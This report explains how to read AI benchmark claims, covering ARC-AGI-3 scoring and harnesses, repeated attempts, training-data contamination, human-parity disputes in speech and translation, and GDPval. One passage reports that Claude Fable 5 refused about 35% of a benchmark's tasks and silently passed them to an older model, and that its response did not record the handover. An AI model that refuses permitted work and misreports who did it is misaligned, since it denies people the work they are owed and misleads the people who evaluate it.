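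The score is higher when the AI wins in fewer moves. For each level, the testers divide the human baseline by the number of moves the AI took and square the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% of the credit and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Unsolved levels score zero, and later levels count more.

Squaring the ratio makes a score harder to interpret. A result of 40% could mean that the AI solved fewer than half the levels, or that it solved all of them with about 58% more moves than the baseline. The foundation squares the ratio because otherwise an AI that needed twice as many moves as a person would still get half the credit. The score doesn't penalize thinking, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move.

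That paper also argues that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning, although the designers meant the games to test reasoning. The foundation thinks perception is not the obstacle, because models solved some of the games through the same text interface once researchers gave them suitable software around the model, called a harness. But one of those harnesses let the model run code on its record of the game, which could have helped it both read the grid and plan. If perception is the main difficulty, some of the rise in scores may come from models reading grids better.

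### How the foundation made its human baseline

The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each candidate game, with no instructions and no second attempt. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for every game they finished. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The foundation set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

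The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true in the sense that at least two out of ten people solved each game, and for many games six or more did. A typical person might not solve them all. The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who gave up before finishing it.

A score of 100% is therefore much better than the average person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the testers' gameplay logs that they scored 48% on average. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but an average well below 100% is unsurprising when the baseline counts only successful players.

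The testers had little reason to save moves, since the foundation paid them for finishing games. The models had little reason to either, since they were not told how they would be scored. But people had to stop after 30 minutes at most, while the models had no such limit on their thinking. The baseline is reasonable for measuring how much experience a player needs to learn a game, but not how much time that learning takes.

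### A perfect score on the public games

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 held-out ones. Of the held-out games, 55 are "semi-private", and the foundation sends them to companies' servers when it tests commercial models. The other 55 are fully private, and the foundation uses them for its annual competition.

In August 2026 Nvidia announced a score of 100% on the public games, which Huang cited when investors asked about AGI. Nvidia had run Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 inside its own agent system, AVO. AVO keeps a lasting memory of what the model has tried, and a supervising program intervenes when the model gets stuck repeating itself. The system completed all 183 levels in 6,624 moves.

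Chollet objected within hours. According to *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, he said that a perfect score on the demonstration games was not a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and compared the claim to saying you had finished a video game after clearing only the tutorial.

The foundation had already shown that a program can score 100% on the public games without learning anything. It released one that replays the moves of human players. Nothing suggests that Nvidia did this, and its model received no description of the rules or goals. But people who can see the games can adjust a harness until it works on those games, even without meaning to.

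In an experiment described in the foundation's paper, researchers built harnesses using three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised an earlier Claude model's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% without AVO, but the 70-point difference doesn't measure how much Nvidia's software contributed. The subtitle of Nvidia's article says that AVO "elevates" the model from 30% to 100%, though Nvidia warns in the article against reading the difference that way. The lower score came from the semi-private games and a different reasoning setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the foundation had time to test only one setting on ARC-AGI-3, so 30% may not have been the best the model could do even on the standard harness. Isolating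 AVO's contribution would require running the same model with and without it on the same unseen games.

Still, the harness probably helped a great deal. 新智元 reports that Nvidia's perfect public score was the third in six weeks, after those of two other systems, Tycho and VISTA. All three used Claude Opus 5, but their software was quite different. The model could evidently do much better on these games than its official score suggested, at least with help from people who had access to the games.

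Sources disagree about whether the public games are harder than the held-out ones. The foundation's paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones under the official harness. That fits the paper better, but one model's results aren't enough to show which description is right. Readers should not estimate a held-out score by adjusting a public score up or down.

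### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Unlike Nvidia's result, both of Astra's scores come from tests that the foundation ran itself on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes that it writes. The "Provider Adapter" uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these preserve its private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record of a long game instead of cutting off the beginning.

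The foundation tested Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, since each is the best of six results. The gap between the two setups was 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort.

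The foundation runs each test only once. Astra did worse on the standard harness with low effort than with none, which is odd and may be partly chance. Readers should therefore not make much of the difference between 98.6% and 99.9%. The difference between the harnesses is much too large and consistent to dismiss as chance.

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 in computing, less than the $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7%, because the model kept its earlier reasoning and didn't have to work everything out again. The cheaper run still cost about $340 per game, while the foundation estimates that it paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. A claim that Astra learns as efficiently as a person should therefore specify that efficiency is measured in moves rather than money.

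The result is impressive on that count. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it learned to win, and acknowledges that this was wrong.

Many reports then mistakenly compared scores from different setups. They set Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, against the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this error and admits that TNW's own coverage had made it too. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

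The comparison between companies depends just as much on the setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*) but 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, which puts it almost nine points ahead of Astra.

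ARC Prize's *Results* reverses the order, listing GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Fable's score is so far above 79% that it presumably comes from an adapter too. The foundation's policy is to label the harness for each result, but the table lists these scores without a label, in the same column as Claude Opus 5's 30.16% and GPT-5.6's 7.78%. A reader who saw only that column would greatly overestimate how much the models themselves improved between July and November.

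### Whether an adapted harness is fair

OpenAI argued for the adapted settings in July 2026, five weeks before it launched Astra. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

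OpenAI argued that it trains its models to work with these features and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A test that switches them off measures a setup its customers rarely use. The people who took the test could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the adapted setup is in one respect closer to their conditions.

The foundation favors a standard harness because it allows models to be compared under the same conditions. It also believes that a future AGI should manage with this minimal interface, and it wants to avoid measuring the intelligence of the people who designed the harness. The Duke experiment shows that this is a real danger. With the adapter, the foundation also can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves, so it knows less about how the model reached its answers.

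Chollet's response to OpenAI's July results, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, set sensible limits on how companies can run the benchmark. He ruled out any harness that was made to solve the benchmark or has knowledge of its format built in. He accepted general settings that the company offers to every customer and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that allowing these settings could make comparisons between companies less equal, but he accepted that as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

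Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate result by this rule, because general memory features do not tell the model how to play, and TNW notes that any developer can use the ones in OpenAI's adapter. TNW objects that an assembled system earned the score, while OpenAI sells a model. The objection is fair for developers who buy access to the model and build their own software around it, but people who use ChatGPT or Codex also get the memory features.

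The score supports a claim about what OpenAI's system can do, but the standard harness is better for comparing its underlying model with a rival's. The same reasoning applies to The Decoder's headline, which compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private games with the official harness.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

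The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It reported that Astra had surpassed its human baseline and called this a major milestone, but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". According to TNW, the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to make that claim.

Its reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. A move in a given situation always has the same effect, every game has a definite end, and all of them fit on a small grid. Learning such games is one of the many skills a person can acquire. A system could master these games and still be unable to learn a new job over several months.

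The foundation says it made clear at launch, when the leading models scored below 1%, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. That warning deserves more respect than if it had first been given after the result. A supporter of OpenAI might still accuse the foundation of changing its standard, because it described its official leaderboard as a way for the public to sense how close AI is to human-level general intelligence and is already planning harder tests.

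Astra's result removes a common argument against claims of AGI, which is that AI scores poorly on unfamiliar puzzles. Aguilera Briones, for example, rejected such a claim under Chollet's definition partly for this reason. Anyone who makes that argument now needs a different test to support it.

### How repeated tries change a score

Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. This can make an unreliable system look excellent. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it succeeds at least once about 83% of the time.

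Requiring a model to succeed on every attempt lowers its score. A model that solves a task 95% of the time solves it five times in a row only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

| Chance of success on one try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 77% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A company could truthfully announce 83% for the first model, while a stricter tester could report 77% for the third model, which is far better. Readers can't tell much from either figure unless they know the number of tries and the rule for counting them.

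The appropriate rule depends on the work. When an AI searches for a mathematical proof, one success among many failures may be enough, because a computer can check which proof is correct. An AI that pays a company's bills needs to be right every time, because a wrong payment goes out before anyone can compare five attempts.

A model's attempts at the same task are seldom independent. If a model always solves the same 30% of tasks and always fails the rest, five tries leave its score at 30%. The calculation gives the highest score that extra tries could produce for a model with that average, so it shows how much they may have raised a published score but can't be used to correct it.

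*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, measured consistency directly. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some AI model had got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

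The scores fell because the models sometimes failed questions they could answer on another try or in another wording. If they had always missed the same questions, their scores would hardly have fallen. Even a small error rate can cause such a drop. A model that made mistakes at random on only 3% of tries would get five in a row right about 86% of the time. But an employer would notice these lapses, because they affect tasks the model has apparently mastered.

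Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The worst performance on easy questions may matter more for a claim that AI matches people in general, because people rarely get such questions wrong.

### Test questions in the training data

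A model can also do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions, or many others like them. The foundation found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of its test. The testers gave the model each puzzle as grids of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. They didn't mention the benchmark or explain the numbers, but the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning.

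This suggests that Gemini 3's training data contained a lot of ARC material, but not that the secret puzzles had leaked, because the public ones use the same colours. The foundation is more worried that a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions. If the secret puzzles resemble the public ones, this works even if nobody has seen the secret ones. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of its test, whether or not the developers intended it.

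For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones. It also requires companies to agree not to keep the semi-private games, but admits that some leakage is possible over time. It did not accuse OpenAI of training Astra on lookalike games. Only OpenAI knows for certain whether its training data contained such games.

The fully private games are safer from leaks, but competitors are free to design a system for these games alone. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, according to Faisal. A competition score like this is much weaker evidence of general ability than a similar score from a model that nobody had prepared for the test.

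SWE-bench Verified, once a leading test of programming ability, tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software by running automated tests on its fixes. The research group Epoch AI (2026) recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 but said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and OpenAI found that many of the automated tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

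Flawed tests and memorized fixes are worse together than either is alone. If a test rejects a correct fix because it does not match some unstated detail, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that works out its own. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory. A company that still cites SWE-bench Verified should explain why its result is free of these problems.

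### Which system took the test and who ran it

The model named in a benchmark score sometimes did only part of the work. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused about 35% of the tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that a separate log recorded the switch but the response itself did not. The evaluators then gave separate results for the tasks Fable 5 had completed alone, since a combined score would have measured both models.

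The developer's policies can also prevent a test. Some evaluators withheld their secret questions from Fable 5 because of Anthropic's new data-retention rules, according to *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model. A missing score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company is hiding a result.

The people who run a test may have their own interests. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts donations and free computing credits from AI companies, including some whose models it tests. Its reputation also depends on people continuing to care about its tests. The foundation discloses its donors, gives them no special access to the private games, and requires staff with a stake in a company to stay out of decisions about it. Three outside academics review its methods, but not its individual results.

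The foundation's safeguards look good, but it has not followed all its published rules. Its policy limits each test on the semi-private games to $10,000, while all 12 of Astra's runs cost more than $17,000. The rule may be out of date, since ARC-AGI-3 is expensive to run. Readers could spot the discrepancy because the foundation published the costs, and it also publishes replays of the games. Outsiders can rarely check a company's internal benchmark this way. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked up OpenAI's internal test of how often Astra makes things up and found that OpenAI had not even stated the number of questions.

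### Choosing and revising the numbers

A company also decides which results to put first. OpenAI opened its announcement of Astra with near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, a mathematics benchmark and a cybersecurity benchmark. TNW reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its broad Intelligence Index, the same as the previous model and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both accounts are accurate, because Astra was much better at some things and worse at others. Artificial Analysis also chose which tests to average, so its index is no more neutral than OpenAI's list of highlights.

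OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). This may be the most revealing omission, because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which makes GDPval more relevant to a claim of AGI than puzzle games. OpenAI may have an innocent reason for leaving it out, but readers have reason to ask for the result before accepting the other scores as a substitute.

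Companies can also change their numbers after publishing them. Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had altered five figures. It changed the rate at which Astra made things up from 4.2% to 2% and then back. It also raised an older OpenAI model's score on the cybersecurity benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%, which reflected a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Some changes helped competitors, so not all of them look like attempts to make Astra look better.

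OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the setup. Reuel and Hardy were more suspicious and described re-running tests until the score improves as "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI data company Snorkel AI said scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain any change to a published figure.

The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed between the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch and the published version. The draft gave 98.6%, which is the score the foundation lists for Astra at maximum effort with the adapter. The published 99.9% matches the run at high effort. OpenAI probably switched to the better of two genuine results, but choosing the best of several runs raises a score in much the same way as allowing extra attempts.

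### What a score report must disclose

A reader can judge a benchmark result only if the report gives:

- the exact model and reasoning setting, and whether another model answered any of the questions;
- the version of the benchmark, and whether the tasks were public or held out;
- the harness, who designed it and whether they had seen the tasks;
- the scoring rule, including what a score of 100% means;
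- the number of runs and attempts, and how the testers combined or chose among them;
- the cost, and any limits on time or moves;
- what the developer knows about test questions, or close imitations of them, in the training data;
- who wrote, ran and paid for the test, and who had access to it beforehand;
- any correction to a published figure, with the old number and the reason for the change.

"99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" leaves out details that ARC Prize has published. GPT-6 Astra earned that score on 55 semi-private games in a single run costing $18,817, at high reasoning effort and with OpenAI's own memory features. Its best score on the standard harness was 62.7%. A score of 100% roughly means matching the median number of moves among people who completed each level. OpenAI would still have to disclose whether it had trained Astra on similar games.

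## Checking the comparison with humans

In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said the model was "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's baseline counts only the people who finished each level. The same performance might have fallen short of parity with expert puzzle solvers.

"Human-level" means little until someone says which humans. A tester has to decide how many people to test, how skilled they should be, what to pay them, and how much time and which tools to give them. The tester also has to choose whether to use their average, median or best result. Many testers skip this work or say little about it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports on 101 benchmarks for AI that interprets images and found that 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

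### One score against two groups

Suppose an AI scores 72 out of 100 on a test of reading medical scans. The company first gives the test to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. They average 60, with a standard deviation of 15. It then tests specialists, who average 80, with a standard deviation of 8. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

The AI is 12 points above the crowd workers' average, or 0.8 standard deviations (12 ÷ 15), near their 79th percentile. It is 8 points below the specialists' average, or one standard deviation, near their 16th percentile. The company can therefore truthfully report that its AI beats almost four in five people, even though about five in six specialists score higher than the AI.

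A panel with equal numbers of crowd workers and specialists would give a third result, with a score of 72 near the 47th percentile. The company could then call its AI about as good as a typical participant, even though a panel made up of two quite different groups has no typical participant.

The result also depends on whether the AI has to beat the average person or the best one:

| Human comparison | Expected human score | Does the AI's 72 beat it? |
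|---|---|---|
| Average crowd worker | 60 | Yes |
| Best of ten crowd workers | About 83 | No |
| Average specialist | 80 | No |
| Best of ten specialists | About 92 | No |

The best human score gets harder to beat as the tester adds people, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. The average does not rise this way, but a small group's average can be misleading. If the company tested only three crowd workers, their average would be above 72 about one time in twelve, and the AI would seem worse than the crowd.

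Pay, time and tools also affect the human scores. A specialist who gets a flat fee and has 30 seconds per scan will probably do worse than one who is treating a patient. If specialists normally use software to enlarge and compare images, taking it away lowers the human baseline without improving the AI.

### Microsoft's claim about speech recognition

In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues) that their software could transcribe telephone conversations as well as professionals. They compared transcripts by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4%, but the Microsoft team traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no clear source, so they measured the human rate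 themselves.

Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription company every week. One transcriber typed out each recording and a second person corrected the result. The researchers wanted to know how many mistakes professionals make in their ordinary work, so one week they included the test recordings without telling the transcribers.

The test had two parts. In the Switchboard recordings, strangers discuss a set topic, and the transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong. In the CallHome recordings, friends and relatives chat freely, and the transcribers got 11.3% wrong. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%. The Switchboard part contains about 21,400 words, so the system got roughly 21 fewer words wrong than the transcribers did on that part.

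IBM, which was developing a competing system, repeated the human measurement. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had three transcribers work independently and a fourth, more senior transcriber check each transcript. The transcription company chose all four for the quality of their earlier work and taught them the conventions for this kind of transcript. Before the checking, the transcribers listened to each recording several times and spent 12 to 14 minutes on every minute of speech.

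| Who transcribed | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3% to 6.1% | 6.9% to 8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues took the best checked transcriber's error rate, 5.1%, as the human level and concluded that neither company had reached it. Their system had beaten Microsoft's human figures on both parts, so they could have announced parity by accepting those figures. That makes their conclusion more believable, although IBM also had an interest in showing that a rival had not reached human level first.

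Whether a system beats humans on Switchboard depends on which human error rate is used. IBM's system had a lower error rate than the average for its three transcribers before checking (5.7%), but a higher one than their average afterwards (5.3%). Microsoft's claim is reasonable if "human" means a professional doing routine work, which is how Xiong and colleagues described their transcribers, but wrong if it means a carefully chosen professional with time to listen again.

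On CallHome the choice hardly matters, because even IBM's worst transcriber made far fewer errors than either machine. Saon and colleagues suggest that the machines came closer to humans on Switchboard partly because 36 of the 40 speakers in that part of the test also appeared in the training data.

These systems are old, and their error rates don't show what speech recognition can do now. But the same dispute could arise over a current model, because a company would still have to choose which human transcribers to compare it with.

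### Microsoft's claim about translation

In March 2018 another Microsoft team claimed parity with professional translators on Chinese news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity in advance as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The best machine system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5.

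Microsoft's team was careful. They repeated the evaluation on several sets of sentences, removed raters who missed deliberately damaged translations, and released their data. They also paid for a new human translation because the existing one was poor, with an average score of only 62.1. If Microsoft had kept the old translation, it could have claimed that its machine was significantly better than people.

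The definition itself is a problem, however, because a company that collects fewer ratings has a better chance of reaching parity. A test can fail to find a difference because the translations are equally good, or because it has too few ratings to detect the difference. For example, one of Microsoft's comparison texts was a Google translation that people had corrected. In two rounds of rating, this text was not significantly worse than Microsoft's machine translations, but it was significantly worse when Hassan and colleagues combined those ratings with a third round on the same sentences.

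Two groups of outside researchers used the released data to check the claim. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that some of the machine's mistakes were hard to notice in single sentences. They hired professional translators with at least three years' experience and showed them a human and a machine translation side by side, without revealing which was which. The translators judged some isolated sentences and some complete news articles.

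When four of the translators judged which version better expressed the Chinese meaning, the result depended on how much text they saw:

| Text shown | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |

Raters showed no statistically significant preference when comparing single sentences, as in Microsoft's study, but they significantly preferred the human translation of whole articles. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine gave it three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". Each name might look acceptable in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article would wonder whether they referred to the same app. Microsoft's system translated one sentence at a time, so it could not keep names consistent.

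Other translators judged only the quality of the English, without seeing the Chinese, and preferred the human translations of both sentences and articles. Microsoft had asked its raters about meaning, so its test gave little weight to awkward English.

The second group's paper, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018), examined where the Chinese sentences came from. Only half were originally written in Chinese. The other half had been translated by people from English articles, and Microsoft's system translated those sentences back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

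Toral and colleagues had five people rank human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences. Raters saw the sentences in their original order, each with the ones before and after it. For text originally written in Chinese, the human translation ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's. For text originally written in English, Microsoft's ranked slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the ratings from Microsoft's crowd workers, so the change of raters can't explain it.

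Rater skill also made a difference. Two of the five raters were professional translators and three were bilingual language-technology researchers. On the originally Chinese text, the professionals rated the human translation well above Microsoft's, while the researchers saw a much smaller gap that was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, although their agreement was modest. Non-experts may miss mistakes that a translator would notice.

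The two groups later combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They also commissioned a second professional translation from a company that edited it heavily to make the English flow. Professional translators judging meaning in whole articles preferred the first human translation to the second by 64% to 27%, a wider margin than the first had over the machine translation. The machine translation was not significantly worse on meaning than the second human translation. Microsoft's result could therefore have depended on which translation agency it hired.

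Läubli and colleagues recommended using professional translators as raters, showing them whole documents, judging the fluency of the English as well as the meaning, using text originally written in the source language, and not editing the human translation so much that it loses accuracy. They admit that their own experiments used few raters and only Chinese news, but they make a strong case that Microsoft's test was too lenient to establish parity with professionals. Microsoft had followed what the field then considered good practice, and its data made the problem easier for outsiders to find.

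### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

OpenAI built GDPval, the benchmark missing from its Astra results, to test AI on paid professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. The selected occupations pay well or employ many people, and involve work done mostly on computers. People in these occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

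Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a professional's finished work. The work takes a person about seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human's work with the AI's without being told which was which. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The human work set a demanding baseline because it came from experienced people with good records. The blinding was imperfect because graders might recognise a model's style. In the case of xAI's model Grok, its output occasionally included its own name.

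OpenAI's main measure is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%. OpenAI published the test even though a rival came first, which is some evidence that it had not designed the test to favor its own models. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% (Fortune, 2025).

Ties count in the AI's favour, so if there are any ties, an AI that is only as good as the professionals would score above 50%. For example, if graders judged 20% of comparisons between two equally good professionals to be ties, each would win 40% and score 60% on this measure. GPT-5.2's 70.9% puts it ahead of the professionals unless at least 42% of its comparisons were ties. A company should publish wins, ties and losses separately so that readers don't have to guess the share of ties.

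Graders also disagree. Two human graders reached the same verdict 71% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence of which piece of work is better. Averaging many comparisons removes much of this noise, but not a preference the graders share, such as one for attractive slides. Claude did particularly well on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did better on accuracy.

Newer GDPval figures are harder to compare with people. OpenAI's launch table for professional work compares Astra only with other AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra needed 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, but the number of turns measures efficiency, not whether the work is as good as a professional's.

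### Why winning a task is not the same as doing a job

GDPval covers tasks that someone has already separated from the rest of the job and explained in writing, so a score of 70.9% doesn't mean that an AI can do 70.9% of a professional's job or replace 70.9% of professionals. The AI gets one request and hands in one result, while an employee usually has to find out what the client wants, ask colleagues for missing information and revise the work after complaints.

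Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this difference. They shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This is evidence that clear instructions accounted for some of its original performance, though a newer model might handle the shorter requests better.

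GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on personal data, a company's own software, knowledge nobody has written down, or talking to other people. Even within the 44 occupations it covers, up to 40% of a job could be outside the test, because an occupation qualified as "predominantly digital" if 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on the important and frequent ones.

The models in the first study did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their scores fell steadily as the tasks became longer. Jobs include both short and long tasks, so an AI that outperforms people on most short tasks could have a good average score and still be unable to finish a project that takes a month.

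An average also doesn't show how bad the failures are. When other professionals reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, for example because the AI insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so no more than about one piece of work in 55 was catastrophic. For someone who hands in five pieces a week, that would average at most one catastrophe every 11 weeks. Patwardhan and colleagues did not measure how often the human professionals made comparable mistakes, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5 was more dangerous than a person. An employer would want to know both rates before replacing anyone.

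Someone also has to check the AI's work. GPT-5 produced its results about 90 times faster than people, who took an average of 404 minutes. Reviewing a result took 109 minutes, and if it wasn't good enough, the professional had to do the task from scratch. After including these steps, and allowing the AI one attempt, the work was 1.12 times faster than without AI. The same calculation with GPT-5.2's score gives about 1.7 times, assuming that reviewing takes just as long and a tie is good enough to use. This would be a large gain for an employer, but it comes from a professional using AI rather than an AI doing the job alone.

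Despite these limits, GDPval is good evidence that AI can produce certain documents as well as experienced professionals can. To support a claim about whole jobs, a company would need to give the AI a role for several months, with the same colleagues, systems and changing instructions as a human employee, and compare its results with the employee's.

### Questions to ask about a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for what AI developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests, already covers much of what a reader needs to check a comparison with humans. Its rules on human baselines would suit almost any subject. The follow-up study *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found that the developers gave many of the details inconsistently and left a few out altogether.

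The following questions combine the standard's main points with the weaknesses that researchers found in the speech and translation claims:

- How many people took the test, what were their qualifications, and how did the testers recruit them?
- Did the testers pay them for finishing or for doing well?
- How much time did they have, and could they use the internet, their usual software or AI? Did the AI have the same resources?
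- Is the human figure an average, a median or the best result, and did the testers calculate the AI's score in the same way?
- Did the people and the AI do the same tasks, with the same instructions and number of attempts?
- If people judged the results, were they skilled enough to notice an expert's mistakes, and did they know which work came from the AI?
- Did they judge complete pieces of work or short extracts?
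- Where did the tasks come from, and could their origin have made them easier for the AI?
- If the company reports no significant difference, how large a difference could its test have detected?
- If there is no human baseline, why not, and what does the company offer in its place?

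## When a company sets a target and marks its own work

In October 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of having an "automated research intern", an AI that helps to develop better AI, by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". The technology site Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

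Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". Jungco's (2026) headline, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, omitted that qualification and presented the claim as fact, although the article attributes it to OpenAI.

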